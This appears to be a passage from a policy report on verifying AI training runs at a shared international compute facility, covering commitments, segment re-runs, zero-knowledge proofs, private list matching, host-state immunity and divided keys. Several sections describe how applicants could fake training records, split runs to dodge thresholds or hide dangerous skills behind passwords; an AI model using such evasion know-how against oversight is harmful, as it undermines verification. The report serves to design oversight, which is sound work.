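An applicant and a facility that rely on an enclave both have to trust the chip maker. Two other methods reduce that dependence. Reviewers can repeat small parts of a training run and compare the results with the applicant's records, or the applicant can supply a mathematical proof about its secret files. Both methods start with cryptographic commitments to the applicant's files.

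### Fixing the files in advance

To make a commitment, the firm runs its file through a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. The standard function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a number that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number. A firm that submits the number for its training data today therefore can't present different data next month and claim it is the same.

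Short secrets need extra protection. If the firm's commitment were a hash of its model's size alone, a rival could hash every plausible size until one matched. The firm can prevent this by appending a long random number to the size before hashing and revealing that number only to someone entitled to check.

The firm can also reveal one document without revealing the rest. Suppose its 80 billion tokens form 40 million documents. The firm hashes each document, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that a document belongs to the dataset, the firm reveals the document and 26 of the intermediate hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. Reviewers could pick documents at random and read only those.

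A commitment, or fingerprint of a file, proves that the file is the same one as before, but not that the rules permit it. The fingerprint of a virus-research dataset looks just as random as the fingerprint of repair records. A commitment also doesn't show that the firm trained on the file.

### Repeating part of the run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to check how a developer had trained a model in its own data centre. Chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of the run that explained how those weights came about. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the run. Shavit adapted the last step from "proof of learning", a 2021 method for settling who had trained a model. At a shared facility, the firm's run would go through these steps:

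1. Before the run, the firm commits to its code, settings, starting weights and data, including the order of the data.
2. During the run, the machines save the weights every 3.4 hours, which divides the fortnight into 100 segments. The facility records a commitment to each saved copy.
3. After the run, reviewers choose five segments at random.
4. The firm delivers the files for those segments to a trusted cluster, a small, separate group of chips that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the files match the commitments.
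5. The cluster loads the weights from the start of a segment, repeats the training and compares the outcome with the weights saved at the end.
6. The cluster reports only whether the segment passed.

The repeat won't match the saved weights exactly. Chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary from run to run. The reviewers therefore need a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a test from earlier research. If the original segment moved the weights from *W*₀ to *W*₁ and the repeat ends at *W*₂, the segment passes when

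distance(*W*₂, *W*₁) ÷ average of distance(*W*₁, *W*₀) and distance(*W*₂, *W*₀) < ε.

If both versions moved the weights by 100 units and ended 2 units apart, the error is 2%. A tolerance ε below 2% would fail an honest firm, and a very loose one would let a dishonest firm hide changes. Baker and colleagues note that in some training experiments, the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

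Repeating five of the 100 segments takes 5% of the run's computing. By the formula for random audits, it would catch a firm that had faked 20 segments 67% of the time, but a firm that had faked one only 5% of the time. A firm may need only one false segment if it joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, because only the join is false.

Choi and colleagues therefore add a test that takes less computation, so reviewers can apply it to every segment. A model fits text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. In experiments with GPT-2 and with two models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters, the advantage peaked right after the segment that contained the text. If a firm's records came from a different run, the peak would be missing or in the wrong place. Reviewers can also use these measurements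 to put an upper estimate on how much of the declared data the firm secretly skipped. Such checks can add as little as 1.3% to a run's computation.

They also concede that any check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. That matters a great deal for a rule against dangerous data, because 0.01% of the firm's data would be 8 million tokens, or about 60 books.

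### Records that pass but are false

An applicant could choose starting weights that are close to the model it wants and claim they are random. It could also arrange or invent training data so that each update pushes the model in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues propose requiring the applicant to fix the random numbers that determine the starting weights and the data order, in a way that reviewers can verify.

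That remedy only partly works for the firm, because it starts from a finished model. Nobody can regenerate those weights from a few random numbers, so reviewers would also need records of the run that produced them. Reinforcement learning adds another problem. The model often generates its own training data during the run, so the applicant can't commit to that data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest instead examining how the applicant generates the data.

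An applicant might also split one long run into several short ones to stay below the monitoring threshold. The last weights of one run would then have the same fingerprint as the first weights of the next, which would reveal the split. But the applicant could avoid the match by changing a single weight, which produces a completely different fingerprint and has almost no effect on the model. Reviewers would therefore have to compare the fingerprints and also measure the distance between the two sets of weights on the trusted cluster.

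Malicious code is harder to rule out. A program could pretend to train while copying in finished weights that the applicant had hidden in the data, and a re-run would produce the same weights without revealing the deception. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply the outer structure of the training program and let the applicant fill in only certain parts. The rule that turns errors into weight changes might have to fit into 10,000 characters, which would leave little room for malicious code. An applicant with an unusual training method would have to rewrite its code, and the method might not fit the inspectors' structure.

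None of these defences comes with a proof that it works against every attack. Choi and colleagues call theirs an opening proposal. Two years later, a working paper by Baker and colleagues, not formally peer reviewed, still listed tests for faked records among the open problems.

A re-run also can't show that the chips did nothing else. In their report, re-running workloads is one part of a system with six largely independent layers of verification. Sensors or network taps would account for the rest of the chips' time, and whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies might expose people who had helped to fake the records.

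### Who guards the trusted cluster

The cluster needs the firm's decrypted weights, data and code to repeat a segment. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a trust to manage training data, acknowledges that its verifiers would have to decrypt the weights and suggests relying on legal duties of secrecy. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep the secrets. Re-runs therefore still require the firm to trust a machine with its secrets, although a smaller one.

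The cluster used for re-runs can't be very small. As Shavit notes, a saved copy must include the running totals that common training methods keep for each weight. With typical settings, the complete copy is about seven times the size of the weights, or 1.4 TB for the firm's model. That would fill the memory of 18 H100s before any work began, so the cluster might need three eight-chip machines. Those 24 chips would take about 14 hours to repeat one segment and almost three days to repeat all five.

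Even so, a cluster that only re-runs segments is easier to protect than a machine hall. It doesn't need a network connection, and nobody loses much if it stands idle while guards supervise a repair. Shavit proposes disconnecting it from the outside world, giving it no permanent storage, and having either a neutral party or both sides oversee it.

Baker and colleagues have the inspecting side supply and secure the chips, because it fears a false pass, while the developer's side controls the room around them, because it fears theft. The developer's guards block radio signals, watch the screens, search people who leave and limit how much information comes out. A bribed guard could still defeat this, but developers already run that risk in their own data centres.

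With many applicants, the outer guards would have to change. A firm's government could guard the room while the firm's files were inside, and another government could take over for the next applicant. The cluster would have to erase everything before each change of guard, because the new guards would have no reason to protect the previous applicant's secrets.

The inspectors and the firm may also disagree about which chips to use for the re-run. If inspectors use chips they trust, the firm may have to convert its code, and different chips round numbers differently. If they use the same model of chip as the original run, a hidden function in the chip could fake a passing result. Inspectors could imitate the firm's chips in software on a trusted computer, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this could cost about 10,000 times as much.

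Shavit designed the trusted cluster for runs in the developer's own data centre. If states accepted that arrangement, the shared facility could shrink to a few dozen chips, and the developer would bring only its records. But inspectors would then have to account for the use of chips in buildings the facility didn't control.

Someone also has to store the records. One hundred complete copies of the firm's model would take up 140 TB, and each is worth stealing. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data encrypted, in its owner's own jurisdiction, and perhaps for only a few days. The facility would hold only the fingerprints. It would have to treat a missing file as a failed check, or a dishonest applicant could avoid detection by losing the evidence. They also suggest saving programs until better detection methods exist. This would deter cheats, but it would give thieves more time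 and so give up some of the protection that short storage provides.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted cluster. It follows the same logic as using preloaded bubble detectors to compare warheads, but the applicant proves a statement about a calculation instead of an object.

The applicant commits to its weights and translates the calculation into equations. A verifier then tests the equations at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if two lines agree at a point chosen at random from a million, they are almost certainly the same line. Proof systems apply this idea to curves that encode billions of multiplications, with far more points to choose from. Random masks hide the weights and the intermediate results.

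Developers could use such proofs to support three claims. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a particular output. A proof of training shows that a committed model came from running a declared method on committed data. A third kind of proof shows that a finished model achieves a certain score on a test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of this third kind, in which the auditor chooses the test only after the developer has committed to the model.

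The applicant does almost all of the extra work. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the auditor can check a proof in less than half a second. Every government could check the same proof on its own computer, without trusting the facility, the chip maker or any other government. The governments would only have to agree on who chose the test questions, and each could contribute some.

Early systems were far too slow for large models. In 2024 the Kaizen system needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate 20,000 steps would take 204 days, and the firm's model is about 10,000 times larger than that classifier. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, another system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed its input once. The paper calls the overhead of such proofs prohibitive.

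Proofs of what a finished model does have since become much faster, as Liang and colleagues and *Sable* (2026) show.

| Source | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | Score on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | Score on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | Processing 1,000 tokens, without hiding the weights | About 16 to 24 seconds, calculated from its published rate |

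Liang and colleagues added up timings of separate operations on artificial data, so a complete proof might take longer. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, but this is done only once per model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached 70 billion parameters by proving only a random sample of a model's layers, in a single run.

### How far away a proof of training is

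There appears to be no published proof of a full training run for a large language model, so the cost for the firm can only be a rough estimate. *Sable* gives a rate for FlashProve, a recent system that does hide the weights. It takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on an H100. If that rate held for the firm's model, proving one pass through all its data would take

0.56 × 10^−12 × 10^11 parameters × 8 × 10^10 tokens ≈ 4.5 × 10^9 seconds,

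or 142 years on one chip. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading, so the proof would need some 425 chip-years. The training itself takes 3.8. The firm would therefore do about 110 times as much work to prove its run as to carry it out, and its 100 chips would be busy for more than four years. At zkLLM's rate the ratio would have been about 6,000, partly because zkLLM ran on an older chip.

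The estimate of 110 is probably too low because it assumes that the backward half of each training step is as easy to prove as the forward half, and it leaves out the computation needed to commit to new weights after every step. At the rate Liang and colleagues measured on an older A100, each commitment would take about 3.6 hours on one chip. With 1.2 million steps, that could more than double the total.

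Some developers have less to prove because they train only an adapter, a small addition to a model whose other weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds to prove one such step on 2,048 tokens. At 17 seconds a step, proving the firm's 80 billion tokens would take about 21 years on the equipment and model used in that test. The firm could also reduce the work by proving only a random 1% of its training steps, which on the first estimate would cost about as much as the run itself. This approach would have the same weakness as spot re-runs, because a single false step would probably go undetected.

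Testing the finished model is much more practical. At FlashProve's rate, a proof covering 1,000 test questions of 1,000 tokens each would take about 16 hours on one H100. The firm could produce the proof in its own building, without sending its weights anywhere. Even for this, an enclave would be cheaper for anyone willing to trust the hardware.

These proofs have limits that faster computers won't remove. In Liang and colleagues' design, the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which the firm may consider secret. The firm also sees the test questions, so the facility would need new ones each time. And the proof covers only the model the firm committed to, so a dishonest firm could commit to a harmless model and use its chips to train another, unless usage records or re-runs tied the committed model to the run.

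A proof also needs a rule that can be written as a calculation, such as a limit on operations. For a ban on dangerous data, the firm could at most prove that an agreed AI reviewer had read and approved its data. With a reviewer of 8 billion parameters, that proof would take about 11 chip-years on the same estimate, three times as long as the training. The firm would also need the reviewer's weights to produce the proof, so the facility couldn't keep them secret from the firm.

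Another way to save work is to give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to every intermediate value in a calculation and then reveals the values along a randomly chosen path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But each check also reveals some of the weights, about 1.7 MB at a time. A verifier would need thousands of checks to copy the model, so a facility could allow a few if it kept count.

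### Matching against a secret list

Biologists already use cryptography to screen orders that customers want to keep private. Companies that manufacture DNA receive sequences from customers and send back the molecules. They don't want to make parts of a dangerous virus, but a sequence may be a customer's most valuable secret. The list of hazards is sensitive too, because an attacker could use it to choose what to order.

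SecureDNA is a system that compares an order with the list while keeping both hidden. Ordinary hashes wouldn't be enough, since anyone could hash the sequences of known viruses and look for matches. The system therefore adds a secret key, which it divides among several key servers so that none holds all of it. In the standard method, screening one piece of an order works as follows:

1. The DNA company's computer turns the piece into a number *x*, picks a random number *r* and sends *x*^*r* to the key servers. The random number disguises *x*.
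2. The servers jointly apply the secret key *k* and return *x*^(*rk*).
3. The company's computer removes *r*, which leaves *x*^*k*, and sends this to the hazard database.
4. The database holds the same kind of number for every hazard on its list, and reports whether there is a match.

The key servers receive only disguised numbers. The database receives numbers that it can't turn back into DNA without the key, and the company never sees the list.

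*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes working, open-source software that can screen more than 100 DNA letters a second even on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer. DNA companies and makers of synthesis machines receive certificates that accompany each order. Laboratories with permission to work on a hazard can get an exemption for it and its close relatives. The system also checks for patterns of matches that could mean somebody is submitting guesses to reconstruct the list of hazards. A compute facility with a secret list of dangerous research would need the same defence.

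Screening is not universal, and SecureDNA's long-term aim is a law that would require it. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found flaws in the existing design: the key servers and database never learn who is contacting them, and the system can't detect certain changes to the database's answers. If the ordinary encryption of the connection failed, orders would stay secret but the system would meet none of its other security goals, which might satisfy an applicant but not reviewers.

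The method also works only if the list contains the right entries and the company screens what it actually makes. A customer with a synthesis machine could swap the four bottles of chemicals so that the machine makes a different sequence from the one that was screened. SecureDNA can check all 24 possible arrangements of the bottles, but an applicant has far more than 24 ways to disguise a text.

Private matching would catch little more than exact copies of listed training data. A list of models that nobody may train further would be easier to evade, since changing one weight changes the file's fingerprint. Rules about a workload's purpose or a model's future capability can't be written as lists, and a limit on the number of computing operations doesn't require a list.

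Lists work better for things the rules permit, because an honest applicant wants a match and has no reason to disguise anything. The facility could keep fingerprints of training programs its reviewers had approved, and the firm would need a new review only for the parts it had changed. The facility could check data in the same way. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers trace a random sample of their data to a public dataset, a supplier or the program that generated it. The two manufacturers that licensed repair records to the firm could each file a commitment to those records, and the firm could show that its 50 billion tokens came from them. For the 30 billion tokens written by another model, reviewers could rerun that model on a few of the original prompts. The facility would still have to decide whether to trust the manufacturers, but it could ask them directly, and they have less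 to gain from hiding a forbidden run than the firm does.

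## Protection against the host state

Whatever checks the facility uses, its machines have to be in some country, and that country's government has powers that no other potential thief has. It can enter the building with a warrant, order its citizens on the staff to hand over passwords and keep quiet about it, and seize machines in the name of national security. If its laws don't allow this, it can change them. Fear of arrest makes a dishonest technician work in secret, but criminal penalties can't deter the host state, which controls the police and would have to prosecute itself. The host mainly risks damaging its reputation and its relations with the other member states, and losing the facility.

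### Inviolable buildings and archives

International organisations deal with this problem by treaty. The IAEA signed a headquarters agreement with Austria in December 1957, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). The agreement's central promise is that "the headquarters seat shall be inviolable."

Estonia has a similar arrangement for computers. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 drew attention to how Estonia would keep its government's data in a military crisis (Euronews, 2019). Estonia wanted copies abroad that remained under its own control, and chose a server room in Luxembourg, known as a data embassy. Ten datasets were to be backed up there (e-Estonia, 2020). The treaty on ordinary embassies did not cover such a room, so the two countries signed a separate agreement in June 2017. According to the Luxembourg government's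 bill to approve the agreement (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi*, 2017), the room is not legally an embassy, but its premises are "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution".

| What a host might do | IAEA in Austria | Estonia in Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the building | Only with the Director General's consent | Only with Estonia's consent, which Luxembourg may presume in a fire or similar emergency |
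| Seize machines or files | Property is immune from search and confiscation; archives are "inviolable wherever located" | Equipment is immune from legal process; all stored data count as Estonian archives |
| Intercept messages | Forbidden; the agency may use codes and sealed bags | Forbidden; Estonia may use encryption and diplomatic couriers |
| Put pressure on staff | Officials have immunity for official acts, even after they leave; Austrians may have less | Nobody has immunity |
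| Cut off services | Austria must treat the agency's needs like those of essential government bodies | In an emergency, communications get the same priority as an embassy's |
| Change or end the terms | Changes need mutual consent; the agreement ends by mutual consent or if the agency moves away | Changes need mutual consent; either side can leave on 24 months' notice |

Both texts have provisions worth copying for a compute facility. Austrian law generally applies inside the IAEA's headquarters, but the agency can make regulations that override it. If Austria objects, the agency's regulation stays in force until arbitrators decide. Under the same rule, a host state that passed a new law on access to data could not apply it to the facility until the dispute was settled. The Austrian agreement also protects records that the agency holds but doesn't own, which would cover the files of the firm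 with the 100-billion-parameter model. But its 1957 definition of archives lists manuscripts, films and sound recordings and doesn't mention computer data, so the Luxembourg wording is safer.

The emergency clause in the Luxembourg agreement is sensible, since otherwise a fire could destroy the servers while officials waited for permission to enter, but it also gives a dishonest host a pretext for entry. Even without such a clause, the IAEA has to arrange for utility workers to repair pipes and cables inside its headquarters. A facility could employ its own firefighters and shut down the nearest machines before it let anyone else in.

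Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg has not been tested by a host that wanted the data. Luxembourg is Estonia's ally, and its government told parliament that it hoped to make the country a centre of digital trust. At an international compute facility, however, some applicants would come from the host's rivals.

### What enforces the promises

Both agreements send unresolved disputes to three arbitrators, as the IAEA's safeguards agreements do. If the parties' two arbitrators can't agree on a third, the President of the International Court of Justice can appoint one, but under the Austrian agreement only after six months. Arbitration would be too slow to stop someone from copying the firm's weights, which would take less than three minutes over a fast link, and no police force enforces the arbitrators' decision.

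A host can also refuse to arbitrate. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law against the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had an observer office at the United Nations in New York. In March 1988 the US government announced that the law required it to close the office, regardless of its obligations under its 1947 headquarters agreement with the UN. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988) gives the judges' unanimous opinion that the United States had to submit the dispute to arbitration, but the US never did. The office stayed open because a federal judge in New York ruled in June that Congress had not clearly overridden the agreement. The protection therefore depended on the host's own courts, and a more explicit law might have led to a different ruling.

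Secret access by the host state is harder to stop than open closure of the facility. DW's *NSA spied on UN, German report says* (2013) relays a claim by the magazine Der Spiegel, based on secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), that the agency gained access to the video-conferencing system at the UN's New York headquarters in the summer of 2012. If the claim is right, the United States broke its agreement as host without openly entering the building, and the UN learned of it from a magazine. Immunity is therefore most useful against warrants, lawsuits and open seizures, where the host would have to break its agreement publicly.

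### The Swift subpoenas

The best-documented case of a state using its jurisdiction over a shared data centre involves Swift, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 2006 it had about 7,800 client institutions, according to the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006). To guard against data loss, Swift stored identical copies of messages for 124 days at two centres, one in Europe and one in the United States. American law therefore reached even the records of payments between two European banks.

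After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on Swift's American operations. The Belgian Privacy Commission found that the subpoenas demanded messages in bulk and did not name individuals. Swift delivered the messages to a "black box", which the Treasury searched. Swift (2007) says it negotiated limits: each search had to concern a specific terrorism investigation, each search was recorded, and Swift's auditors reviewed every query on site. Swift told its board and the central banks that oversee it, but not its customers, because its policy was not to comment on subpoenas.

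American newspapers disclosed the programme in June 2006. In September the Belgian Privacy Commission concluded that Swift faced a conflict between American and European law, and criticised it for substantial errors of judgement and for not telling European authorities from the start. The EU's privacy regulators ruled against Swift in November, as EDRi's *Article 29 Working Party expressed its opinion in the SWIFT case* (2006) reports. But the Belgian government would not go to court to stop the transfers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. In December the public prosecutor decided not to act. Two years later the Privacy Commission concluded that Swift had complied with Belgian law, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*.

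The lasting change was in where Swift kept the data. Members of the European Parliament had asked it to stop copying European data to the United States or to move its second site out of American jurisdiction, according to Finextra's *Swift re-architecture proposals to allay data privacy concerns*. Swift opened a centre in Switzerland as part of a project that Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B International E-news, Issue 61* put at €150 million. From January 2010 it kept messages between European customers only in its European and Swiss centres, according to Swift (2010).

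Because this would have cut off much of its access, the United States asked the EU for a new agreement, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010). In February 2010 the Parliament rejected an interim version by 378 votes to 196, according to Hunton's *European Parliament Rejects the SWIFT Agreement* (2010). It approved a later version in July. Since August 2010 Swift has had to answer binding requests for data it holds in Europe. Messages between European and American customers still go to all three centres, according to Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

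Moving the data gave Europeans a say in the terms of US access but did not end that access. If a compute facility backed up a firm's checkpoints in a second country, that country's government could demand them, as the US Treasury demanded European payment data from Swift. Swift could hand over useful data only because its central systems decrypt messages to check them. If the banks alone had held the keys, Swift could have produced only unreadable files in response to a subpoena.

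Swift had no immunity, but a facility with inviolable archives could refuse a subpoena in any country that had recognised its immunity. The founding treaty could also require the facility to tell applicants about every demand for their files. Limits like those Swift negotiated would be much less useful to an applicant. An auditor can confirm that officials searched payment records only for terrorists, but a single copy of a model reveals the whole secret, whatever the official purpose of the search.

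### Dividing the keys

The facility can try to leave the host nothing useful to seize, rather than rely on the host's promise. The firm can keep the key to its own files in its home country. But the facility needs its own keys, for example to approve software for the enclaves or unlock the machines' enclosures. If one director held these keys, the host could order that person to use them.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several parties. Suppose any three of five governments should be able to use the key *s*. A program picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and defines the curve

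*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*².

The first government receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key. The first three governments, for instance, can calculate

*s* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3).

For every possible key, a different curve passes through the same two points. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so two governments that pool their shares learn nothing about *s*.

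Each government should keep its share of the key outside the host state, or the host could seize all five. The governments should also avoid assembling the key on one machine. Each can instead apply its own share and send only the result, much as SecureDNA's key servers do.

If five governments each hold one share of the key and any three shares are enough to use it, three governments that collude can misuse the key. Three that refuse can also block its use, because the remaining two are too few. Raising the threshold means that more governments must collude to misuse the key, but fewer are needed to block it. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. In general, if a key has *n* shares and *k* of them are enough to use it, *k* parties can misuse it and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it, and these two numbers always add up to *n* + 1.

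| Rule | Parties who can misuse the key together | Parties who can block it together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

These figures understate the importance of alliances. Suppose the United States and an ally hold two shares, China and a partner hold two, and a neutral state holds the fifth. Under a three-of-five rule, either side needs only the neutral state's agreement to act. Under a four-of-five rule, each side also needs help from the other, and either could halt the facility during a political crisis by withholding its shares.

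The facility could use different rules for different actions. One government might be enough to stop a run, since stopping it reveals nothing, while approving new software could take three. Releasing the firm's files could also require the firm's own key, so that even all five governments together could not open them without the firm. The facility would then have to treat the firm's refusal as a failed check, just as it would a missing file.

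Divided keys protect files in storage, but during a run the chips hold the firm's decrypted weights, and the host's soldiers could reach a running machine without needing any government's share of the key. The machine therefore has to erase its keys and cut its power when somebody opens the enclosure. Erasing a key of a few dozen bytes is almost instantaneous, and without the key the host cannot decrypt the files on the disks.

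A state could buy the same type of enclosure and practise for years until it found a way in without setting off the alarm. It could also set off the alarm to disrupt a rival's run. Erasure protects the secret, but the host can still take the chips, which would be valuable in themselves under a cap on computing.

### Mixed staff and several sites

Technicians from rival states can watch each other, but a host can put particular pressure on its own citizens. A treaty could give them full immunity for official acts, yet their families and property would remain within the government's reach. Keeping the host's citizens away from key shares and from machines that hold decrypted weights would be safer. The facility would then need more specialists from abroad, and the host would have to admit them. Austria promises not to expel IAEA staff for anything they do in their official capacity, and the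 facility would need the same promise from its host.

Building sites in several countries would let an applicant choose the host it feared least. Swift offers a limited version of this choice, since countries outside its two home regions can ask to change zones. If two rivals each hosted a site and sent work to the other's, each could retaliate if the other stole from it. The threat of retaliation might deter both in normal times, though probably not if one of them expected a war.

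The firm could also divide a single model between two sites, so that neither host had all the weights. The sites would have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run. A model of this size might pass about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kB, from one half to the other for each token, and as much in return during training. For the firm's data, this comes to

2 × 20 kB × 8 × 10^10 tokens ≈ 3.2 × 10^15 bytes,

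or about 21 gigabits per second for two weeks. Fibre-optic cables can carry that much, but the facility would have to give up the slow outgoing link that makes weights hard to steal. At that speed, a thief could send out the whole model in about 76 seconds. Dividing the model makes it harder for one host to seize and easier for a hacker to steal.

### The state behind the chip maker

Jang argued that confidential computing protects weights regardless of the host country's legal system. A court there can't order the facility to hand over a key that only the enclave can use. But the applicant then depends on the legal system of the country where the chip maker is based.

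That government might order the company to certify an unprotected machine as genuine, which would have the same result as the forged attestations that TEE.fail made possible. Or it might order the company to sign altered firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, which the chips would accept as a normal update. There appears to be no public evidence that any government has done either to a maker of AI chips. The closest public precedent is from February 2016, when a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone would have run the software only if Apple had signed it. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone another way, so no higher court settled whether it had that power. The Swift subpoenas stayed secret for more than four years, and an order to a chip maker might too.

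A public log of firmware signatures would make secret updates harder. The manufacturer would publish a fingerprint of every firmware version it signed, in a log whose entries nobody could delete. The firm's key server would reject any machine whose firmware had not been in the log for, say, 30 days. Major web browsers already use similar logs for the certificates that identify websites. The log would show only that an update exists, so somebody would still have to read the source code, and check that it matches the logged firmware, to find out whether the update is malicious.

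False certificates need a different remedy, because one extra entry would be hard to notice among the entries for millions of chips. The facility could record each chip's public key on delivery, in front of inspectors from several states, and the firm's server would accept only those chips. A forger would then need the private key inside one of those chips to impersonate it. A manufacturer that had kept copies of the private keys could still help the forger.

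Joint inspection of the hardware could in principle uncover hidden functions. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. They call for open designs for the most sensitive functions, and for ways to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its published design. Both are still research problems, and manufacturers would then have to adopt the designs. Scanning would also cover only a sample of the chips.

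Devices outside the AI chips are easier to inspect, and Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states vet some of them together. Such a device could limit the outgoing network link. Even if a manufacturer had tampered with every AI chip, the chips could only send out the firm's weights through a device that the manufacturer had not made.

A foreign government that controlled the chip maker would still need someone inside the facility to take the weights out. If that government were also the host, it would already have power over the police, the electricity supply and many of the workers. The facility should therefore not be in the country where its chip maker is based, which for now rules out the United States if it uses Nvidia chips. Putting it in a small neutral country would separate control of the chip maker from control of the site, but that country might find it hard to refuse a request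 from a much larger one.

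## Three applications worked through

A facility would combine these methods, and the best combination depends on what the applicant needs to hide. This section covers three invented applicants: the firm with the 100-billion-parameter model, a university with patient records, and a health ministry whose data could help someone cause a pandemic. In each example, the facility has enclaves in guarded machines, slow outgoing links and a small trusted cluster for re-runs, and a treaty forbids the host state to enter.

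### The firm

The firm wants to protect its weights and a new training method. It files a summary of the job, with commitments to its weights, data and code. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so the firm should expect both governments to learn its research plan when it applies.

Suppose the training program has 10,000 lines, of which 9,500 match a program that reviewers approved earlier. Reading only the other 500 saves the reviewers a lot of work but does little to protect the firm's secrets, because those lines contain the new method. The draft allows only listed techniques, and Scher and colleagues would treat a novel one as evidence of forbidden research. They exempt research on specific applications, such as industrial automation, if it doesn't advance AI's general abilities.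 The firm could claim this exemption for its work on machine faults, but somebody would have to read the method to judge the claim. Two reviewers whom the firm has accepted therefore read the 500 lines in a closed room.

No person sees the weights or the data. Inside an enclave, an agreed check confirms the model's size and the number of tokens, and an AI reviewer reads the data. A counting program stays in the enclave during the run, and other programs test the checkpoints for dangerous skills. Afterwards, the trusted cluster repeats five of the run's 100 segments, and the finished model leaves on an encrypted disk.

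The counter would stop a run that went over the limit, and the commitments would expose a swapped dataset. But the screening would probably miss a dangerous skill hidden behind a password, a forbidden procedure spread across thousands of documents, or a single false segment. The two reviewers could still leave knowing the method, and a technician with a few minutes alone at one machine might get the weights.

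### The university

The university wants to train a public 70-billion-parameter model on the records of two million patients, at about 25,000 tokens each. That makes 50 billion tokens and

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^10 = 2.1 × 10^22 operations,

so the run needs approval. Anyone can read the code and compute the fingerprint of the starting weights, which settles what kind of run it is without exposing a secret. Only the records need protection.

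Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could presume approval for medical runs of this size, which gives applicants a motive to call their work medical. Reviewers therefore have to confirm that the records are real. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the trusted research environments that health researchers already use, such as OpenSAFELY in England. Researchers send their code to the data, and only results that have passed a check for sensitive content can leave. The facility could likewise send its checking program to the university's encrypted records. Bloomfield and colleagues note that existing environments have not been shown to be able to handle large AI training runs.

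Reviewers might also want to read some records themselves. If 1% of the records were a cover for something else, a random sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% were, the chance would be about 10%. Either way, 100 patients who never applied to the facility would lose some privacy. The hospital's own doctors could read the sample instead, but the facility would then have to trust the hospital.

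The university started with weights that the original developer had published, but the finished weights need protection. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, so these weights may contain passages from patients' records, which a stranger might extract if the university published them. An agreed check could give the model the opening lines of 10,000 records, count how many it completes correctly, and release only the count. If the count were too high, the university would have to keep the model private or train it again with a method that limits the influence of each record, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

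Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that such training has already restored access to hazardous information about pandemic agents in models with public weights. The facility can test for this by asking the original and the finished model the same questions, which is easier here than with the firm's secret model. But the facility can't control what happens after publication, when anyone could train the model further in a run too small to need approval.

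An administrator who broke into the machines would find little worth stealing except the patient records. At four bytes per token, the records take up about as much space as the firm's weights, so copying them all out over the slow outgoing link would take more than two weeks. The link protects individual patients much less, because one patient's record could be copied out in less than a second.

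### The ministry

The ministry has measured how changes in a virus affect its spread and its resistance to vaccines. It wants a model that predicts when a vaccine is about to stop working. A leak of the firm's data would cost the firm money, but the ministry's data could help a reviewer, or someone who bribed one, make a more dangerous virus.

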